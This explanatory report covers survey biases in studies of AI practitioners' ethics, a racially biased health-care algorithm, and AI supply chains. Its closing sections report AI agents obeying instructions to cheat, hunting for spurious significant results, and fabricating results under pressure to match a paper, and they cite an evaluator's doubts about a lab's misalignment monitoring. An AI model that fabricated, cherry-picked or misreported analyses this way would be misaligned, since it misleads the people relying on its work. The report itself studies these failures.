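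A large company could test whether lack of knowledge or lack of time keeps its teams from checking for bias by randomly assigning the teams to four groups. One would get a course on bias checks, another two extra days for a check before each release, a third both, and the last neither. If only the teams with both improved, the company would know that lack of knowledge and lack of time were both obstacles. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues would share what they learned on the course.

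Outside reviewers would then have to test the released models for unfair differences between groups. Asking the teams would be less reliable, since people who have just taken a course on bias know what they are supposed to say. Reviewers should also record whether anyone on the team checked for these differences and what the team did about the result, because a model may have been fair to begin with.

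If 20% of teams normally run a check, the experiment would need about 80 teams in each of its four groups, or 320 altogether, to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Few companies build that many models at once, so most would have to run the experiment over several years or start by comparing just two groups.

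## How far can the answers be trusted?

Most of the errors in these surveys probably make practitioners look more concerned about ethics, and more careful in their work, than they are. People who care about the subject are more likely to respond, and most people describe their own conduct generously. The errors can be large. In the UCL survey of AI researchers, a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would move one of the main results by almost ten points.

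### Who answers

O’Donovan and colleagues sent each researcher an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The team gives its response rate as 7.6%, using a standard definition that counts partly completed questionnaires. But the published percentages describe the 4.3%.

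Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Its size is:

bias = (share who did not respond) × (respondents' result − non-respondents' result)

Among the university researchers who answered, 47% said AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission before training on public text or images. That share might have been 10 points lower among those who didn't answer. If university researchers had the same 95.7% nonresponse rate as everyone else, the survey would then overstate support by about 9.6 points (0.957 × 10), and the true figure would be about 37%.

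Sampling error, the kind pollsters usually report, is only about 1.5 points for a sample of this size. Sending ten times as many invitations would cut it to half a point but would not change the 9.6 points.

Nobody knows whether the difference is 10 points. Non-respondents might hold the same views as respondents, or favour permission even more. Based on the numbers alone, the true share could be anywhere from 2%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 98%, if they all did.

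O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to take part. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* notes that its interviewees volunteered and may care more about fairness than most practitioners. If so, these studies overstate how much practitioners care. They probably overstate practice too, because a data scientist who cares about bias is more likely to check for it. The gap between belief and practice could therefore look larger or smaller than it is, depending on which of the two the studies overstate more.

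A small follow-up of non-respondents would help more than a bigger survey. The UCL team could pick 400 of them at random, then phone or pay them until 300 had answered the question about permission. This would show how much non-respondents differ from respondents, to within about six percentage points, though the other 100 people's answers would remain unknown.

Researchers usually can't calculate a response rate for surveys of practitioners, because nobody has a list of practitioners. According to *Worse Than Spam* (2017), random sampling of software developers is usually impossible unless a company lets researchers use its list of employees. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* that reliable figures on how many software professionals there are, and where they work, rarely exist. Holstein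 and colleagues used snowball sampling, which leaves no count of the people who saw the link and ignored it.

### What people will admit

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good. In *Unraveling honest responding*, Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026) distinguish conscious deception from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers. A data scientist who once compared a loan model's errors for men and women may sincerely remember doing it for every model. Both kinds of deception inflate reports of bias checks and reduce admissions of data misuse.

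Fear of the employer has similar effects, and it can stop people from answering at all. Some practitioners declined Oldfield's survey for this reason. Junade Ali, who wrote a report based on a poll of software engineers, told Computer Weekly that people don't feel "able to speak up". Anonymity, however, may encourage people with a grudge to exaggerate their employer's failings, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

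The simplest remedy is a question that makes the embarrassing answer easier to give. A survey could include the question "Some teams test every model for bias, while others lack the time or the data. Did your team test its last model?" and offer "No, but we meant to" as one of the answers. Zaal and colleagues reviewed 121 experiments on reducing social desirability bias, and such face-saving wording worked in all 18 experiments that tried it. Those 18 experiments came from only four papers, and 12 came from a single paper, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests, but the wording takes almost no effort to try.

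### Questions that hide the individual's answer

Two other methods let people admit something without revealing it to the researcher. The first is randomised response. *More is not always better* describes a version in which each person secretly flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or just say yes.

Suppose 1,000 data scientists use this method to answer whether they have ever tuned a model on its test data. About 500 get heads and say yes whatever the truth is. If 600 people say yes in total, about 100 of the other 500, who answer truthfully, must have done it, or 20%. Nobody can tell from a yes whether that person did it, because the answer could have come from the coin.

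A list experiment hides the answer in a count instead. Researchers show a random half of the respondents three harmless statements, such as "I used Python this week". The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have released a model without a bias check that my employer required". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them.

Suppose the harmless statements are true of 80%, 40% and 10% of people, so the first group's average count is 1.30. If the second group's average is 1.55, then:

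share who released a model without the check = 1.55 − 1.30 = 0.25, or 25%

*Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that this subtraction works only if the extra statement does not change how people answer the others and if people count honestly. The mixture of common and rare statements also matters, because anyone who reports four out of four reveals that every statement applies to them, including the extra one.

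This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 respondents, the 25% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 2 points for a direct question. Zaal and colleagues cite an estimate that list designs produce about 14 times as much noise as direct questions. The surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed had 201 participants on average. A list experiment of that size would give a result of 25% plus or minus 21 points, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

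These methods also fail fairly often. List experiments reduced bias in 15 of the 29 that Zaal and colleagues reviewed, and randomised response and its relatives did so in 8 of 19. Eight of the failures came from one paper designed to find when randomised response fails. In that paper, innocent people sometimes refused to say yes when the method required it, for fear of seeming guilty, which makes the estimate too low.

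Studies of academic misconduct have had mixed results too. In *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, 1.1% of British biologists admitted plagiarism when asked directly, while a list experiment gave 4.2%. But for taking other people's ideas, the list experiment gave an impossible negative share. Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020) tried a list experiment and a relative of randomised response in a large survey of academics. In *Handle with Care*, they advised researchers to avoid both methods or use them cautiously.

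*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compares survey answers with records of behaviour. The researchers surveyed 2,500 participants on Prolific, a website for paid research, about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. A list experiment with the rest gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also examined the chat histories of 408 Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4% had used it on a study.

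About 63% of the people in the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole survey sample should have said yes. The two groups may differ, though. The 408 had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and one forgotten lapse or one chat misclassified by the software would be enough to count someone as a user. The list experiment, which guaranteed privacy, closed little of the gap, perhaps because many people had forgotten their lapses.

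No survey of data scientists seems to have used either method. *Social desirability bias in attitudes towards sexism and DEI policies* (Boring and Delfgaauw, 2024) used a list experiment with workers, so employees will take part in one.

The closest model is a Dutch survey of academics from every field, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) used randomised response only for the two most serious questions, because it takes longer than the ordinary questions they used for the rest. They estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. A polling company sent the invitations and passed on only anonymous data, so the research team never handled respondents' email addresses. Even with 6,813 respondents, the estimates had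 margins of error of about 1.4 percentage points. A survey of data scientists could copy this arrangement, but it would need several thousand respondents.

### Answers that nobody wrote

Since 2023 researchers have also had to ask whether a person wrote the answers. De Souza Santos and colleagues ran two surveys on Prolific in 2025, one of software practitioners and one of software engineering students, and judged 49 responses to be false or written by AI. Two participants, one in South Africa and one in the United States, described using ChatGPT on different programming tasks, but their answers had almost the same sequence and tone. A commercial detector rated 38 of the 49 responses as entirely AI-generated and 7 as entirely human, though some of those 7 closely resembled the others.

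Participants' use of AI to answer surveys is probably a small source of error for now. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of it. But people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to use it on studies, so the rate could be higher among data scientists. Workers also had little reason to fear rejection. Of the submissions in which workers had used AI against explicit instructions, researchers approved all 60 that they had ruled on.

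Invented answers about bias checks would probably describe sensible, conventional practice, which would make practitioners look better and more alike than they are.

### Who pays and who is missing

Anaconda polls its own audience, and only 11% of its 2021 respondents gave data scientist as their main job. Its audience tends to use open-source software, so they are probably more likely than other practitioners to know about free tools for testing fairness. This would raise the reported rate of fairness testing.

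Respondents may also shift their answers towards what they think the sponsor wants to hear. Zaal and colleagues found only three experiments on this, two of which showed an effect. The direction of the effect can depend on who is answering, so we can't correct every company poll by subtracting a fixed amount.

Academic studies have a different gap, because most recruit in the same few countries. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, most include Americans and 62 include people from Britain or elsewhere in Europe, but almost none include people from Asia. The UCL survey ran only in English, which may partly explain why it drew few people from China. Even *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, which covered 43 countries, averaged fewer than ten people per country, too few to describe practice in most of them. We can't tell which way this gap skews the worldwide picture, because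 laws and employers differ so much between countries.

Few of these studies include staff from the laboratories that build the most advanced models, and in those that do, these staff have little effect on the overall results. If 50 of the 4,260 UCL respondents worked at such laboratories and all 50 changed their answer from yes to no, the share answering yes would fall by only about one percentage point, even though their decisions may affect far more people than those of the other 4,210. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to obtain as more of the field moves into companies with reasons for secrecy.

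Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) make a wider criticism in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, a review of 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but the papers used the term so inconsistently that, according to Tahaei and colleagues, they created an "illusion of representation". Fifteen papers didn't disclose who had funded them, 38 didn't report testing their materials beforehand, and only one reported several rounds of the same survey.

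A survey can be accurate overall and still misdescribe a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite two British health surveys, one of which put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and the other at 6%. Their results for people who identified as European showed no such gap. A survey of data scientists could likewise misdescribe its few Black respondents, who might be the first to notice certain kinds of bias.

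Tahaei and colleagues also object that people who take surveys rarely have a say in the questions, and they want researchers to write questions together with the communities they study. Their review did not cover surveys of practitioners, some of which do better. Holstein and colleagues, for instance, based their questionnaire on interviews with practitioners. But the objection still applies to people outside these surveys who are affected by practitioners' work. People whom a bank turns down for loans don't appear in a survey of the bank's data scientists, and they had no part in deciding what it should ask.

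### What the words mean

In statistics, "bias" has the older meaning of any systematic error, including errors unrelated to groups of people. A data scientist who corrects a faulty temperature sensor has dealt with data bias in this sense. If she honestly answers "yes" when a survey asks about steps against bias, she inflates the figure for checks on bias against groups of people.

Oldfield says in a footnote that nobody has yet defined "fairness" in enough detail for teams to prioritise it. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents will have understood terms differently, and they left "open source" undefined because its meaning is disputed.

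Moral words in a question can also change the answers, as the wording of questions about responsibility did. Most of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2018 said they would refuse to write unethical code. In the 2024 survey that IT Brew describes, 74% of developers said they would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as one for watching citizens. The samples and years differ, so wording can't explain the whole gap. But calling code "unethical" strongly implies that people should refuse to write it, while someone can regard a surveillance feature as useful security.

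Survey designers can avoid part of this problem by asking about a specific action, such as "Did anyone compare the model's error rates for at least two groups of people?" This wording would exclude the temperature sensor.

### Which results survive these errors?

A survey error that stays the same every year doesn't change the trend. If a survey always overstates by 10 points the share of data scientists who check for bias, a rise from 25% to 40% still means a true rise of 15 points. This is the best defence of imperfect surveys and a good reason to repeat questions word for word.

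However, social desirability bias probably doesn't add a fixed number of points. Suppose half of the people who don't check for bias say that they do. If the true share who check rises from 20% to 40%, the reported share rises only from 60% to 70%, so the survey shows half of the real improvement.

The bias in survey answers can also grow over time. Admitting in 2018 that your team never checked for bias may not have been very embarrassing, because few teams did. In 2026 the same admission might contradict the company's published policy. If more people now hide the truth, a survey could show progress where there was none. This is a reason to be cautious about the rise in routine checks that practitioners report, although misreporting is less likely to explain new job titles and written records.

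Large differences can be trusted more than trends or small differences. Fewer than 1% of the UCL respondents said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. For AI researchers as a whole to match the public, almost 38% of the non-respondents would have to hold this view, roughly forty times the share among respondents, which is very hard to believe. But non-response could easily create or hide a gap as small as the four points between university and industry researchers on explicit permission.

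Experiments within a survey are safer still. McNamara and colleagues randomly chose who would read the code of ethics, so both groups came from the same pool of volunteers and had the same reasons to look good. Those biases could make everybody's answers too virtuous, but they can't easily create a difference between the groups. They could hide a difference if almost everybody gave the virtuous answer whether or not they had read the code.

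### What would a better study combine?

Deng and colleagues call for more studies that follow people over time or observe them at work. Their review includes only two controlled experiments. Researchers could get stronger evidence by asking the same practitioners the same questions every year, randomly varying the wording to measure its effect, and comparing some answers with code and documents.

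The comparison with records would make the other answers more useful. Suppose 50% of practitioners in a large survey say their team checked its last model for bias. Auditors then inspect the code and test reports for a random sample of these models. They find evidence of a check for 70% of the teams that said yes and 10% of those that said no. The corrected share is:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

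The researchers could repeat the audit every few years to learn whether people had begun to exaggerate more, which no questionnaire can establish alone.

The audit would also have errors. Companies that let auditors in are probably more careful than those that refuse, and a team may have run a check without keeping a record. Telling respondents about the audit beforehand would probably make them more honest, because they would have good reason to expect someone to check their answers. Psychologists have tried to get the same effect by attaching people to a fake lie detector, but that requires deceiving them.

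## What do the gaps mean for the machine learning systems being built now?

A skipped check harms people only when it leaves a fault in a system that somebody uses. Outsiders seldom get the records they need to trace such a fault from start to finish. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) got them for software that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they found that the software underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted costs instead of illness.

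The developers of that software trained it themselves for one purpose. Many practitioners now adapt general-purpose models that another company trained, and a few laboratories decide how those models behave. AI agents also now do much of the coding and analysis. Most of the surveys predate these changes, so applying their results to systems built in 2026 requires some inference.

### From the choice of target to a faulty system

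Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs more time with nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software scores patients to help decide who gets one. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

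The fault began when the developers trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, although the programme needed to find the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they got less care. Suppose each illness leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, and the software selects anyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000. A White patient then qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five. Removing race from the data would not have changed this, because the software never used it.

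Better data would not have solved the problem either. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, engineers built less biased algorithms when their data represented the population well. But here, even if the cost records had been perfectly accurate and covered every patient, the software would only have learned more precisely how much less the health system spent on Black patients.

An ordinary bias check could also have missed the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues used this test, where Y is the outcome of interest:

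average Y at a given score, Black patients = average Y at the same score, White patients

The software roughly passed with cost as Y but failed with illness as Y. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. The developers' industry tended to use cost as Y. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

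So a developer could have answered "yes" to a survey question about bias checks and still released this software, because a tool that assumes the target is correct can't reveal that it's wrong. Deng and colleagues report that fairness tools mostly test a model's predictions and give practitioners little help with earlier steps, such as exploring the data.

At release, the hospital relied on doctors to decide whom to enrol, but they corrected little of the racial bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

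Monitoring might have caught the problem years later. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer evidently had the data to find this earlier, but the study doesn't report whether anyone there had looked.

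The researchers also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

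A developer could defend any of these targets, but the last nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. In the study's best-known result, closing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which aren't known in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

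Nobody published what the developers believed, so the case doesn't show a gap between belief and practice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a model based on cost, and that compliance teams may have lacked the knowledge to audit it. This is plausible, but it is a guess based on the outcome. A developer who cared deeply about fairness could also have chosen to base the model on cost.

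### Do laws, data and markets matter more than beliefs?

If a caring developer could have built this software, perhaps surveys of what practitioners believe are beside the point. Software across the industry usually predicted cost, which insurers already had in their records, and customers wanted the programme partly to save money. But because access to care was unequal, cost was a poor measure of how much care patients needed.

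Evidence from other fields also supports this objection. Practitioners rank privacy first where the law requires them to consider it, and Deng and colleagues report that companies often write policies, create jobs and set aside money when they merely expect regulation.

But the repair of the health software counts against the strongest version of the objection. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and cost. This cut the number of excess illnesses among Black patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The law, the customers and the underlying records had not changed, but somebody had noticed that cost and need differed, and the company was willing to act.

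Laws can also produce only the appearance of a check. Deng and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that American companies responded to anti-discrimination laws by setting up personnel procedures, which courts treated as evidence of effort even where the underlying practices stayed the same. A bank could similarly respond to a fairness law by setting up a committee that approves every model.

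Laws and markets probably determine whether a company pays to check a system for faults. If it does, whether it checks the right things depends on its practitioners' knowledge and authority. Their general concern about bias seems to matter least, so a survey about specific decisions is probably more useful for predicting faults than one about values.

### Adapting a model that someone else trained

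In 2018, the bank's data scientist would have trained her own loan model. Now she might also adapt a general-purpose model to read applicants' letters explaining missed payments and summarise them for a loan officer. She didn't choose that model's training text and may be unable to inspect it.

Deng and colleagues find growing evidence that generative AI has widened the gaps in practitioners' knowledge. In studies from 2023 and 2024, user researchers and policy officers said generative systems felt more opaque than earlier models that sorted cases into categories. Some designers didn't know enough about what a general-purpose model could do to explain it to users. Chatbot developers also lacked tools for testing whole conversations, since standard fairness software doesn't cover problems such as invented facts or emotional manipulation.

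The data scientist can compare loan scores across groups because they are numbers. Summaries of applicants' letters are harder to compare. They could be unfair because they leave out a divorce, or call one applicant "careless" and another "unlucky". She can still test for this by giving the model pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's name and asking loan officers to make loan decisions from the summaries. If the decisions differ, she will know there is a problem but not its cause, and she may have to ask the model's supplier to fix it.

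The supplier may not regard this as its job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was up to someone else, usually outside their team.

One participant, whose work was far removed from any finished product, compared it to making pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation didn't check them for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know about it. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. But people close to the finished product also passed responsibility on. One technical lead, whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients, was relieved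 that programme managers dealt with customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

If everyone in such a chain expects someone else to run the bias check, nobody runs it, even though each person may honestly say in a survey that bias matters. Ethics questionnaires don't necessarily help. One person who had to fill one in said engineers on a team like his wouldn't know how the data storage was secured, because IT support handled that.

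Widder and Nafus also found people who looked beyond their own part of the work. A team at one company received videos of garment workers from a client who called the project "object tracking". The engineer who watched them saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. She knew what the software would do because she had looked at the data, which people who adapt a finished model often can't see.

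These interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, all but one of the 27 interviewees identified as men, and the sample can't show how common the attitude is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still uses them to explain how responsibility gets lost. Deng and colleagues found relatively little research on supply chains, but what they found is consistent with this explanation: developers of general-purpose models may lack data on real users, while the companies that adapt the models can't see how the developers designed them. A company that wants to audit its system for bias may need sensitive data that another company holds.

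Lawmakers have begun to divide the responsibility. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, and the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components. The same source describes California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of whether laws written for people can deal with misconduct by AI agents.

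Making a company responsible for the risks of a system it uses is of limited use if the company doesn't know about them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why it may not: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers may not know of the risk themselves, or the risk may arise only when several components work together. The paper proposes keeping the company that uses the system primarily responsible, but sharing the duty according to what each company knows and controls. The bank would have to test the summaries itself, and the supplier would have to disclose what it knew about how the model treats different names.

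### A few laboratories decide for many others

If forty banks adapt the same general-purpose model to assess loans, a fault in it may reach them all, whereas a careless team at a bank that trains its own model affects only that bank. The beliefs and habits of the people who build the shared model therefore matter disproportionately, but few of them appear in surveys. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers elsewhere have noticed the concentration of power, but in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, it came up in only 3.9% of the written answers about what worried people most.

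Without surveys of these staff, outsiders have to compare what laboratories state with what independent evaluators find. Deng and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in outside organisations to assess models' risks before release. But they warn that this work isn't truly independent when the laboratory pays for it, because the laboratory chooses what to assess and sets the terms. They add that AI developers lack a reliable way to learn from one another's serious failures, unlike safety-critical industries that review incidents systematically.

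METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

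### Do people ask machines to cheat?

Once people delegate work to AI agents, ethical practice depends on what they request and on whether the agent complies. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied both in 13 experiments, published in *Nature*. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple computer program do it. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had nearly the same results:

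| How people reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without saying how to get it. A bank manager who tells an AI agent to "get the default rate down" is in a similar position. The agent could do this by rejecting everybody in a poor district, without the manager ever having asked for discrimination.

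But people usually give agents written instructions, and these may be dishonest less often than the dial settings suggest. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions, and by their own account they asked for cheating in about a quarter of them. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people to. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to cheat slightly more, wanting a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a person 85%.

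The machines differed from people much more in how they responded to instructions to cheat. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying. Four language models obeyed about 95% in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most of the models. Köbis and colleagues got the best results by ending each request with an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, so a company relying on such bans would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

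The participants were members of the public playing for cents, and data scientists with careers at stake might behave differently. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the findings about people will probably hold for longer than the findings about models.

### Will an AI agent produce a misleading analysis?

Newer agents refuse crude fraud in at least some tests. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor asked each of two agents to change a recorded result from 0.710 to 0.850 because it contradicted the team's hypothesis. Both refused, and one, running Claude Opus 4.7, offered to rerun the experiment and look for errors instead.

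Coding agents are much less reliable when nobody mentions cheating. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which nothing had any effect, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 lowest at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%.

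An agent can reach such rates without inventing a single number. If it runs k unrelated tests where there is no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is:

1 − 0.95^k

If there is no real effect to find, 15 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 76 tests have a 98% chance. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so these figures are only rough estimates for them, but an AI agent can run dozens of such analyses in minutes.

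Agents can also lean towards a conclusion because of an opinion stated in their instructions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told agents to analyse data rigorously but gave them opposite opinions, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when they chose what to report. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real link.

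An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they were shown. The experts often disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are only a rough guide. A manager who reads one sensible report can't see the 99 analyses behind it. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so twenty attempts would cost about $34.

Some evidence points the other way:

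- In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 people expected agents to hunt for significant results or cherry-pick them. The logs of two projects showed the opposite, as the agents gave up marketable claims in favour of negative results.
- *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested two agents with an instruction to pick whichever defensible result best fitted a hypothesis. One agent's verdicts changed but its estimates did not, so a reader who checked the numbers could have caught the problem.

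Pressure to confirm a result can lead AI agents to invent one. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two agents a published paper with its data and code. Under neutral instructions, both recognised when an analysis could not be completed. When the instructions nudged them to match the paper, they instead made up plausible results, using numbers from the paper to fill the gaps.

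Biostatisticians reported a similar pattern, with far more requests for milder distortions than for falsified results. People also make such requests of AI agents at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that analyses a company's A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. Staff asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether they could justify removing an inconvenient date, and it occasionally gave them what they wanted. The company now audits completed sessions for such searches.

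Suppose the bank's manager asks an agent to show that the loan model treats women fairly. With four fairness metrics, five time periods and three definitions of default, the agent has 60 combinations to try, and it may report the most reassuring result without stating anything false. Nobody has tested exactly this case, and most of the experiments used social science or health data. But the agent faces the same kind of choice as the agents in those experiments, so the bank should choose the metric, period and definition before the agent sees any results.

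Gunsilius and colleagues offer a remedy for cases where the choice can't be fixed in advance. Unlike a person, an agent can be reset and run again on different samples of the data, to see how often it picks the same analysis. They calculate:

λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall)

If λ is 1, the results didn't influence the agent's choice of analysis. If λ is 2, the agent was twice as likely to choose the analysis when chance had made it look good, so a reported 3% probability of the result arising by chance becomes 6%. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5%. But it requires many extra runs and doesn't account for a manager who keeps rewording the request until the answer improves.

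### What should the next surveys ask?

Practitioners have told researchers that generative systems are harder to understand and that other people are responsible for preventing harm. The experiments show that agents can produce misleading analyses. No survey has measured whether practitioners now release more unfair systems because of these changes, so that remains an inference. In a 2026 survey cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, one in five quantitative social scientists said they used coding agents regularly; among economists, 39% did. But it's unclear how many data scientists let agents run their bias checks.

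Surveys of practitioners could ask about the last system they worked on:

- What did the model predict, who chose that target, and did anyone check whether it meant the same thing for different groups?
- Did your team train the model? If not, what did the supplier tell you about its data and its tests, and has the supplier ever fixed a problem you reported?
- Which analyses did an AI agent carry out, and did you specify the method or only the goal?
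- How many analyses did the agent try, and did anyone look at the ones it left out?
- Has anyone asked you to get a better-looking result from an agent, and what did you and the agent do?

Surveys of staff at the leading laboratories need different questions. Researchers could ask whether a failed test had delayed or stopped a release in the past year, who could overrule the result, and whether the company's public report left out anything that would have changed a reader's conclusions. An outside body would have to guarantee anonymity, since California's whistleblower protections cover only some of these employees.

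Researchers can check answers to the questions about agents more easily than most answers in earlier surveys, because agents usually leave a log. If a data scientist remembers an agent running three analyses and the log lists 60, researchers will learn how much agents do without anyone noticing.
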